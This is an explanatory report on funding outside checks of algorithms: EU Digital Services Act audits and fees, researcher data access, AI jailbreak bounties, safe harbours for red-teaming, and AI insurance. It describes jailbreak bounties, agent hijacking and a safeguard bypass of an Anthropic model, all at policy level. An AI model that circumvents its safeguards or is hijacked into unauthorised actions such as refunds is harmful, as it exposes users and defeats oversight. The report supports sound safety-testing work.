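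Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every report online. This would stop employers from replacing or deleting old results, at little cost to the city. But an employer that decides its tool is exempt would still not register an audit, so Wright and colleagues would also change the definition of a covered tool to include any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it.

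## The European Union makes large platforms pay

The European Union (EU) makes companies pay for both the audits and the supervisor, whereas New York City makes employers buy audits but gave its own agency little money to check them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 puts the heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Pornhub and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

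Every year, each of these providers must assess the "systemic risks" of its service and reduce them. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, public health or elections. The assessment must cover the algorithms that recommend posts, place advertisements and moderate content. The Commission can fine a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

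Three articles of the law provide for outside checks, and the money works differently in each.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who gets internal data | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37: yearly audit | The platform | The platform | The auditor | The platform |
| Article 43: supervisory fee | All the large platforms | Nobody, since the law names the Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
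| Article 40: research access | The researcher's own funders | A national regulator approves applicants | The approved researcher | The researcher |

### The yearly audit

The European Commission's rules for these audits define the auditor as the organisation the platform has contracted. This is the auditee-pays model, with limits on whom the platform can hire. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the law, also lists expertise in risk management and technical competence as requirements. According to the European Commission, the platform must write the independence conditions into the contract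 and check that any subcontractors meet them.

These limits only partly remove the auditor's reasons to go easy on a client. The auditor cannot hope for related consulting work, but a platform that dislikes a report can still hire someone else next year. The ten-year limit is also generous. A DSA auditor in its first year could have nine more years of work to protect, compared with five for the auditor in the earlier invented example.

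The ban also has a gap, as Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) point out in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. A sentence added after the first draft of the audit rules allows a firm that audits a platform's financial accounts to do its DSA audit as well. Profit from the financial audit can give the firm the same reason to be lenient as income from consulting.

For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on the platform's compliance. If the auditor cannot examine something or reach an opinion, Article 37 requires the auditor to explain the reason in the report. Readers can rely only on that explanation, and a missing opinion could mean that the platform withheld evidence or that the auditor ran out of time.

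The platform has a month to respond to any recommendations. It can reject them if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may first remove confidential information, in which case only the regulators see the full version. Unlike a New York employer, a platform cannot avoid publishing a bad audit by dropping the tool, because the audit covers the whole service. The platform would have to leave the EU or lose most of its users there.

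### What the auditors report

The latest round of reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and hard to understand. Most companies now compare their protections for children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push users to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub did not change its policy as a result. The rating shows that an auditor can fail the client that pays it, at least when the facts are plain. A clean report would have been easy to expose, because anyone can see whether a website checks ages and the Commission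 had opened an investigation into the same issue in 2025.

Checking how well an algorithm works is harder. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. A count of labels can't show how many TikTok missed, so someone independent of TikTok would have to draw a random sample of videos and judge each one. If 500 of 10,000 sampled videos were AI-generated and TikTok had labelled 300 of those, it would have missed 40% of the AI-generated videos in the sample.

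The law does not oblige auditors to run this kind of test. They must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", but they can do so by conducting interviews and reading documents, examining data, or creating fake accounts and recording what the platform shows them. These methods differ in cost, and Terzis and colleagues call the choice between them a commercial decision with unclear effects on the result. Little is publicly known about what platforms pay for their audits, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fees would cover extensive testing.

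### A levy that pays the supervisor

The Commission supervises the large platforms itself. Taxpayers covered the cost until the end of 2023, according to the European Commission (2024). Since then, the platforms have paid a yearly levy that covers the Commission's costs for the following year.

Each service's fee is proportionate to its average monthly users in the EU. As Prighter sets out, a provider's total cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. In simplified form:

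fee = the smaller of (share of users × the Commission's costs) and (0.05% × net income)

If the costs are €50 million and one provider has 10% of the users, its share would be €5 million. The cap would reduce that fee to €2 million if the provider's net income was €4 billion, and to zero if it made a loss. The other providers would then have to cover the difference, so a profitable company can pay for the supervision of an unprofitable rival.

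The fees are small for companies of this size. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). A provider can owe that much under the cap only if it earned at least €22 billion.

| Year of collection | Year of supervision | Total fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2025 | About €58 million |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million |
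| 2026 | 2027 | €42.9 million (estimate) |

The European Commission spent only €42.6 million of the money for 2025, mainly because it hired staff later than planned and had lower IT costs, and it is subtracting the €15.7 million surplus from the next bill. The fall in 2026 does not mean that the Commission plans to do less. Its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026) puts the full cost of supervision in 2027 at €58.5 million and plans for 270 full-time staff.

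In 2025 the fees paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Total spending averaged about €1.8 million for each of the 24 services listed at the end of the year. Staff cost €21.2 million. Another €5 million went to the EU's intellectual property office for help with counterfeits and similar problems, and €1 million went to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research group that gives technical help in investigations. Most of the money therefore pays for legal supervision and computer systems rather than tests of algorithms. That year the Commission sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings and imposed its first fine under the law.

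A levy removes the main weakness of the yearly audit, since a platform that dislikes the Commission's findings cannot pay a different supervisor instead. The Commission also does not have to secure money for this work from the EU budget each year. But several platforms have challenged the levy in court.

### The court cases over the fee

Meta and TikTok sued over their first fees, for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The Commission had counted users by applying a common method to data from outside companies, and had described this method only in those decisions. The court ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the law empowers the Commission to adopt. The court found no error in the duty to pay. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's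 *Digital Services Act* (2025), the annulled decisions stay in effect until the Commission corrects them, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final.

The companies had also complained about the use of outside data, which in the TikTok case came from the analytics firms SensorTower and Similarweb. The judges did not settle whether this was fair, according to *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025).

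The Commission appealed the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and the TikTok judgment is under appeal too. A judgment is not final while an appeal is pending, so the 12 months do not start. At the end of March 2026, eleven cases over the fees were open: three each from Meta and TikTok, two from Google, and one each from Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that companies suing over the latest fees object to the way the Commission counts users and to its use of a whole group's profits. All the providers nevertheless paid their 2025 fees on time.

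### How a researcher gets internal data

Under Article 40, researchers can get data in two ways, which Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator, and it handles requests to 15 of the large services because they have their EU base there. For data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read, a researcher applies directly to the platform. For internal data, the researcher has to go through a regulator. This second route opened in October 2025, under a delegated act from earlier that year, and it works as follows:

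1. The platform publishes a catalogue of its data and suggests how researchers could use each kind. The European Commission's delegated act makes clear that these suggestions do not bind the regulator.
2. The researcher files an application through an online portal. It can go to the regulator in the researcher's own country or to the one in the platform's, but the platform's regulator decides.
3. The regulator checks seven conditions. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and be able to keep the data secure. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. As Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains, the applicant must also commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.
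4. If the application passes, the regulator grants the applicant the status of vetted researcher and sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is a legal demand for the data. The regulator has about 80 working days to get this far.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. The regulator decides, and the two sides can also try mediation.
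6. The researcher signs any necessary agreements and starts work. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, notes that the regulator can withdraw access at any time if the researcher breaks the terms.

The law provides no funding for the time spent on the application, the secure storage or the analysis, so a university has to pay for these itself or find a grant. Taking money from the platform is awkward because applicants have to show that they are independent of commercial interests.

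One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot project that went through the procedure in detail. The team applied to the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator rejected the application almost four months later because it failed five of the seven conditions. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team had not proved vetted researcher status, had written too little about its independence, and had not shown well enough that it could protect the data. If a team with this experience failed so many conditions, others will probably need help from lawyers and data security staff, which smaller universities may not have. A single rejection does not mean that the rules are too strict, though, and later applicants can learn from this one.

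### Few applications so far

Before the portal opened, Coimisiún na Meán surveyed researchers about their plans. Of the 116 who responded, 103 intended to apply within the first year, and they expected to make 602 requests in total, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next*. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the opening, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable data access vetted researchers*. Most were for data from social media platforms.

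That figure counts applications received, not approved. Matheson's guide dates from early in the process, when the first reasoned request from Ireland was still expected. Researchers who responded to the survey may have been optimistic, and some may be waiting to see how the first cases go. Lack of funding is another likely reason, since the months of preparation come before any publishable result.

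Researchers have been requesting public data for longer, and whether they get it depends heavily on the platform. X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to the research blog snurb.info. Some application forms asked for far more information than the law requires.

### Penalties for blocking researchers

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because of how X treated researchers. The Commission found that X had set restrictive conditions for access to public data, delayed its reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked independent access, including scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms cannot use prices to restrict research, turn researchers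 away because of their affiliation or location, or use contracts to ban scraping. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the problem.

The fine also covered X's verification badges and its advertising database, so only part of it concerned research access. Elon Musk is trying to overturn the decision in court, and the US government has announced that it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In October 2025 the Commission had also issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard for researchers to get. These findings carry no penalty, and the companies can reply before the Commission decides.

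These cases concern public data. For internal data, the Commission would first need a platform that refused a reasoned request.

### A captive market for accounting firms?

Every large platform must now buy an audit each year, and Terzis and colleagues fear that the "Big Four" accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, will benefit most. In 2017 these firms audited the accounts of 497 of the 500 large US companies in the S&P 500 index. They already have the staff and client relationships, and they have long profited from compulsory audits. Terzis and colleagues recall that two accountants whose names survive in Deloitte and PwC helped write an 1868 British law that required railways to use a form of bookkeeping their firms specialised in.

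The platform controls much of what the auditor does. This is a more serious objection than the small number of audit firms, which might still produce good audits. The platform proposes the benchmarks for judging its own compliance. If the auditor thinks a benchmark is poor, the rules steer it towards a conclusion of "positive with comments" rather than a negative one. A compliance officer, who may be a senior manager at the platform, organises and supervises the audit.

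Large firms can also hire specialists to examine the algorithms, but this creates a second conflict of interest. A subcontractor that wants more work has to please the lead auditor, who has to please the platform. Terzis and colleagues doubt that a subcontractor's negative opinion would always appear unchanged in the final report.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, class paid audits of this kind as second-party, regardless of what the law calls them. They warn of "audit washing", in which an auditor gives a client a good reputation it doesn't deserve, and argue for checks by people who have no contract with the company. They would extend data access to campaign groups and journalists, because university researchers alone will not cover everything.

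Defenders of the system can reply that others can check the auditor's conclusions. The Commission receives the full reports, can demand information from the auditors under Article 67, and has its own experts, and none of this depends on any one platform's goodwill. Vetted researchers can test the same algorithms on internal data and publish what they find. Both checks make it more likely that someone will expose an audit that wrongly clears a platform.

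The reply is convincing for the Commission, which has a secure budget and has shown that it will impose fines, but much weaker for researchers. A few dozen applications cannot cover more than 20 services, each with several algorithms that change during the year. Researchers also choose their own topics, so most audit findings will never be tested again. An auditor deciding whether to overlook a problem in an obscure recommendation algorithm therefore has little to fear from researchers.

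The EU could strengthen this check without more taxpayers' money by spending some of the levy on research grants. In 2025 the Commission spent about €10,000 of the fees preparing for researchers' data access, not counting IT support for the portal. If it had given researchers a tenth of that year's €15.7 million surplus instead of returning it to the platforms, it could have funded 15 projects at about €100,000 each. But the law limits the fee to the Commission's own supervisory costs, so lawmakers would probably have to amend it first.

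ChatGPT's owner, OpenAI, will soon come under all three arrangements. It has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. These duties are separate from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which AI companies pay their own evaluators. The Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so its auditor must judge how far a law written for ranked links and social media feeds applies to a chatbot's answers, and OpenAI will propose the benchmarks.

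## Bounties pay outsiders for each flaw they find

In a bounty programme, a sponsor invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays only those who find one, whereas an auditor earns a fee whether or not the audit finds a problem. Software companies have long paid for reports of security holes this way. Twitter extended the approach to bias in July 2021 with what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty.

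### Twitter's contest

Twitter had cropped pictures for its previews with an algorithm that estimated which part of a picture people would look at first and cut away the rest. In 2020 users noticed that it tended to keep white faces and cut out Black ones, and the most popular posts about it drew hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets, according to Tech Brew. Nobody paid these users. Twitter's researchers then confirmed a bias towards lighter-skinned people and women, and in May 2021 the company began to phase the algorithm out.

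For the contest, Twitter (2021) released the model and the code that turned its estimate into a crop. Anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, could enter between 30 July and 6 August. Entrants could run the model on their own computers as often as they liked, whereas the Gender Shades researchers had only black-box access.

Four judges from the AI and security fields scored the entries with a rubric written by Twitter's machine learning ethics team. Harms that were severe or affected many people earned more points. Tech Brew reported prizes of $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the top three entries, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalisable entry. Twitter paid the prizes, picked the judges and defined harm, but the entrants decided what to test. Twitter also invited the winners to present their work at a public workshop.

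Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize by altering computer-generated faces and watching how the estimate from Twitter's image-cropping algorithm changed. The algorithm preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it disadvantaged disabled people and Arabic text (The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021)). The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* describes a test for class bias on pictures of homes labelled with household income. The algorithm favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects.

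The five prizes totaled $7,000, less than the estimated cost of one Stanford audit. Twitter also risked little by inviting criticism, because it had mostly stopped using the algorithm, according to Hi-Network.

Twitter had described the contest as a one-off. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off most of the ethics team, including its director, Rumman Chowdhury. She co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs bias bounties.

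### What AI companies pay for now

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023 but excluded the behaviour of its models. The company explained that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). It has since started paying for some safety issues, mainly jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

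OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that defeated the model's safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) repeated the offer with five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Participants have to apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

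OpenAI also launched a public programme for safety flaws in March 2026. It covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's secrets, and ways around account controls. Ordinary jailbreaks do not qualify. The top reward is $7,500 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). For conventional security flaws, OpenAI pays up to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

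Anthropic has mostly paid for tests of safeguards before release. It first ran an invitation-only programme on its public models, then offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet deployed, and later up to $25,000 for those of another. Its public bounty policy, posted in May 2026, covers only infrastructure and code. Researchers can report jailbreaks by email, but that programme doesn't pay for them. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, but announced no reward amounts.

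| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public | No terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI Bio, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks of biology safeguards | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic public bounty, May 2026 | Infrastructure and code | Varies; $100 for some minor reports | Public, except people under US sanctions | No disclosure until Anthropic confirms in writing |
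| Anthropic cyber jailbreaks, July 2026 | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None announced | Security researchers | No terms in the announcement |

Sponsors other than the developer can pay for reports of flaws that developers' own bounties exclude. In January 2024 the US Department of Defense opened a bounty on bias in open-source chatbots. The department paid as a possible user of the software, and it did not need a developer's cooperation because the models were freely available.

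AI companies may still fund a contest that an outsider organises. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for breaking the safeguards of leading AI models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If an AI company sponsors such a contest or buys other services from the organiser, the organiser has some of the same reasons to please the company as a paid auditor does.

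### Is it worth entering?

Let *p* be the chance of finding a flaw and getting paid for it, *R* the reward, *h* the hours of work and *w* what the participant could earn per hour elsewhere. The expected return is then:

expected return = *p* × *R* − *h* × *w*

A specialist who could earn $75 an hour gives up $3,000 by spending 40 hours on a bounty, and breaks even only if *p* × *R* is at least $3,000.

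| Reward | Chance of payment needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $50,000 (OpenAI Bio, since July 2026) | 6% |
| $25,000 (OpenAI Bio, before that) | 12% |
| $7,500 (top OpenAI safety reward) | 40% |
| $3,500 (Twitter's first prize) | 86% |

These are top rewards, and typical payments can be far smaller. Soon after OpenAI launched its bounty program in 2023, Fortune (2023) found an average payout of $1,287.50 against an advertised maximum of $20,000. Most payments were between $200 and $300. At that average payout, our specialist would lose money even if certain of success.

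Competition lowers the odds further when only the first finder gets the full reward, as in the GPT-5.5 bounty. Suppose 50 equally skilled specialists each spend 40 hours trying to win $25,000, and there is a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. Each gives up $3,000 of paid work for a 1.2% chance of being first, which is worth $300 on average. The sponsor receives $150,000 worth of labour for an expected payment of $15,000, so the participants bear most of the cost of the search.

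This pattern held in February 2025, when Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge on a demonstration version of one of its models. Of the 339 participants, four won a total of $55,000. That averages $162 per participant, or about two hours' pay for the specialist in the example.

People also enter bounty programs for practice, reputation or the chance of a job. Someone who could earn $10 an hour elsewhere gives up only $400 by spending 40 hours on a bounty, so even a modest reward may be attractive. But a sponsor cannot count on people who accept modest rewards to have the knowledge a particular test requires. A doctor who could spot dangerous medical advice, for example, would usually earn more by seeing patients.

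### Which flaws attract a search

The rewards steer participants towards security holes and universal jailbreaks, which are easy to demonstrate and fix. Someone who suspects that a model gives worse career advice to older people has no obvious programme to enter. Anthropic's public bounty excludes hallucinations, where a model makes things up. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories, but only if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

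Reliability requirements can also exclude serious problems. OpenAI pays for a report of an agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule spares the company from investigating flukes. But an attack that works 10% of the time would succeed about 100 times if a criminal tried it on 1,000 people.

Many flaws, like those of Epic's sepsis model, are visible only in records that participants do not have. A hiring tool's bias may appear only after someone compares thousands of applicants. A bounty could pay for such a study if the deployer shared suitable data, but the sponsor would first have to solve the privacy problems.

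### Finding flaws is not measuring them

Suppose participants report 40 dangerous answers from a medical chatbot. The error rate on their questions is 4% if they asked 1,000 and 0.0004% if they asked 10 million. Most bounties do not record how many questions participants ask. Even if they did, the rate would not apply to ordinary patients, because participants deliberately ask questions they expect the system to get wrong. Estimating the error rate for ordinary patients requires a random sample of real questions.

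A rising number of reports could mean that the system got worse, or that the sponsor doubled the reward and more people looked. Entrants in Twitter's bias bounty could measure bias on their own sets of pictures because they had the model. But a jailbreak bounty pays for one working example, so participants have no reason to spend another week measuring how often the safeguard fails.

A bounty that finds nothing still provides some evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company's bounty before Fable 5's release produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. If every hour had the same independent chance of success, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about three discoveries per 1,000 hours. At a rate just below that limit, ten attackers would still have about a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in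 one 40-hour week. Real attackers may also be more skilled or patient than the bounty's participants, and they can build on one another's methods.

Other testers got further. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief test before the launch. Amazon researchers then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Three days after the launch, the US government learned of their report and imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. No one had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June, so the bounty's result still stood, but it did not cover the flaw that led to the suspension.

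### Bans and lawsuits

Researchers who test an AI system without an invitation can lose their accounts and the money they paid for them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of major AI companies prohibited much of this research. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected works, costing the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

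A ban does more harm if the researcher's other projects depend on the account. If *q* is the chance of a ban and *L* is the resulting loss, the expected return falls by *q* × *L*. A 5% chance of losing access worth $10,000 lowers the expected return by $500, and an unpaid researcher has no reward to offset that. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers respond by choosing milder topics or sharing results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who still do this work, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

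Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner allows. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. It is uncertain how far either law applies to prompting a chatbot, but lawyers have to take the possibility seriously. In its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

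### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies offer researchers two safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue over good-faith research and waives any of its terms that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, it agrees to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, to hear appeals and to restore accounts it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

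Attackers could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues respond that a legal safe harbour depends on what people did, so someone who caused harm or ignored the disclosure rules could not gain protection by claiming to be a researcher. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, since a company must often decide about a suspicious account before it knows the user's intentions. For bans, they propose letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or reviewing suspensions openly. Advance approval has become more important as models have become more capable. Anthropic currently tries to block even some legitimate security work in Fable 5, until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

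The companies would also have to give up the final say on who acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves, and none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection, as Stanford HAI notes. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. But Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy still protects only those who act in good faith "in our sole determination".

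HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It covers unintended outputs and attempts to get past safeguards. Companies that choose to adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised. They also promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else sues over authorised work, according to CyberScoop.

US lawmakers and officials have done less. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) called for government action because a company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal charges. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this research in terms of security flaws, so a researcher testing for bias cannot be sure of protection. The department could also change the policy without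 a vote in Congress. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright-law exemption for research into bias and similar problems in AI.

### Sending a flaw report to everyone it concerns

A researcher may tell only one company about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Others post their methods on social media, where attackers can read them. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes a shared reporting system that Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed in 2025. They wanted a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, company programmes that give outsiders permission to test, and a way to pass reports to every affected developer. Stanford HAI explains that the form borrows from software security so that recipients can reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is.

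*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduces FLARE-AI, a free tool that can send one report to several organisations. In July 2026, only a few had agreed to receive reports. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has drafted a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It rates a flaw by how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone could find and use it. A common scale could help companies set consistent rewards, but this one covers only cyberattacks, so it can't rate other flaws, such as a model treating women unfairly.

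Researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave heads FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Better reporting would make each discovery useful to more people, but FLARE-AI does not pay researchers for the hours they spend finding jailbreaks.

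## Insurers as buyers of audits

A company that insures an AI system has to pay when the system causes a covered loss, so it has a financial reason to find out how well the system works. It can use test results to make customers fix faults, or to charge risky customers more and turn away the riskiest.

### When an audit is worth buying

Let *E*₀ be the claims an insurer expects to pay on a policy without an audit, *E*₁ the claims it expects to pay with one, and *c* the cost of the audit. The insurer gains from buying the audit if:

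*E*₀ − *E*₁ > *c*

In an invented example, an insurer covers a company that sells a customer service chatbot. Each year there is a 4% chance of a $2 million claim, so the insurer expects to pay $80,000. If the insurer buys a $25,000 audit and the company fixes some of the faults it finds, the chance of a claim falls to 2.5% and the expected payment to $50,000. The expected saving is $30,000, which is $5,000 more than the audit costs. If the fixes lowered the chance only to 3%, the expected saving would be $20,000, and the insurer would do better to skip the audit.

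An audit can also pay for itself without making any system safer. Suppose the insurer has 100 such customers, each paying a premium of $80,000. Ninety have expected claims of $40,000 each and ten have expected claims of $440,000 each, but the insurer can't tell which is which. Auditing all 100 costs $2.5 million. If the insurer then drops the ten high-risk customers, it avoids $4.4 million in claims and loses $800,000 in premiums, for a net gain of $1.1 million. The ten dropped companies may go on selling their chatbots uninsured.

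A customer can change insurers when its policy ends, and the new insurer then benefits from repairs that the old one paid for. This is the free-rider problem again, and it gets worse if the audit results are public. Insurers in older industries dealt with it by sharing the cost of a tester.

### Boilers, wiring and cars

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜVs, the German companies that now inspect cars and many other products. The association's members owned the boilers and paid for the inspections through their dues. Because they also insured one another, each had a reason to want the others' boilers inspected.

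William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had examined the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for fire insurers, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894. Insurers paid for the laboratory's early work. Manufacturers later took over the cost of testing their products because insurers and building inspectors had come to expect UL's mark.

Three associations of car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. It has published crash test ratings of new cars since 1995. The institute normally buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot send a specially prepared one. A sister organisation collects insurers' claims and publishes losses by car model, which lets insurers check whether cars that do well in the tests also cost them less in claims.

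| Tester | Who paid | Who chose the tests | Were the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler associations (later TÜV) | Boiler owners, as members | The associations' engineers, and later also the state | No, the owner received them |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers at first, then manufacturers | UL | A list of products that passed, but not the full reports |
| IIHS | Car insurers | IIHS | Yes, by make and model |

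Only the IIHS is an example of insurers paying for tests over the long term. Boiler owners paid for their own inspections from the start, and UL moved to a version of the auditee-pays model once its mark had become valuable.

### The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a US start-up that certifies and arranges insurance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

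Kvist cites UL and crash tests as models, and told Goldman that "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". Toyota does crash-test its own cars, but the ratings buyers compare come from outside organizations.

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An outside auditor checks whether the vendor has the controls in place. This includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation. AIUC then runs thousands of prompts designed to make the agent fail. These test for problems such as invented answers and unauthorised use of software tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard.

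AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international body of financial regulators in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that can issue refunds. The auditor would look for limits on which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can pay. The tester would try to talk the agent into an unauthorised refund.

A certificate lasts 12 months, and the technical tests must be repeated at least every three months to keep it valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Few arrangements for paying for outside checks set such a regular schedule after deployment. Even so, a vendor could switch its underlying model the day after a test and run the new one for almost three months before the next test. AIUC advised the regulators to call for targeted reassessment after any important change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions.

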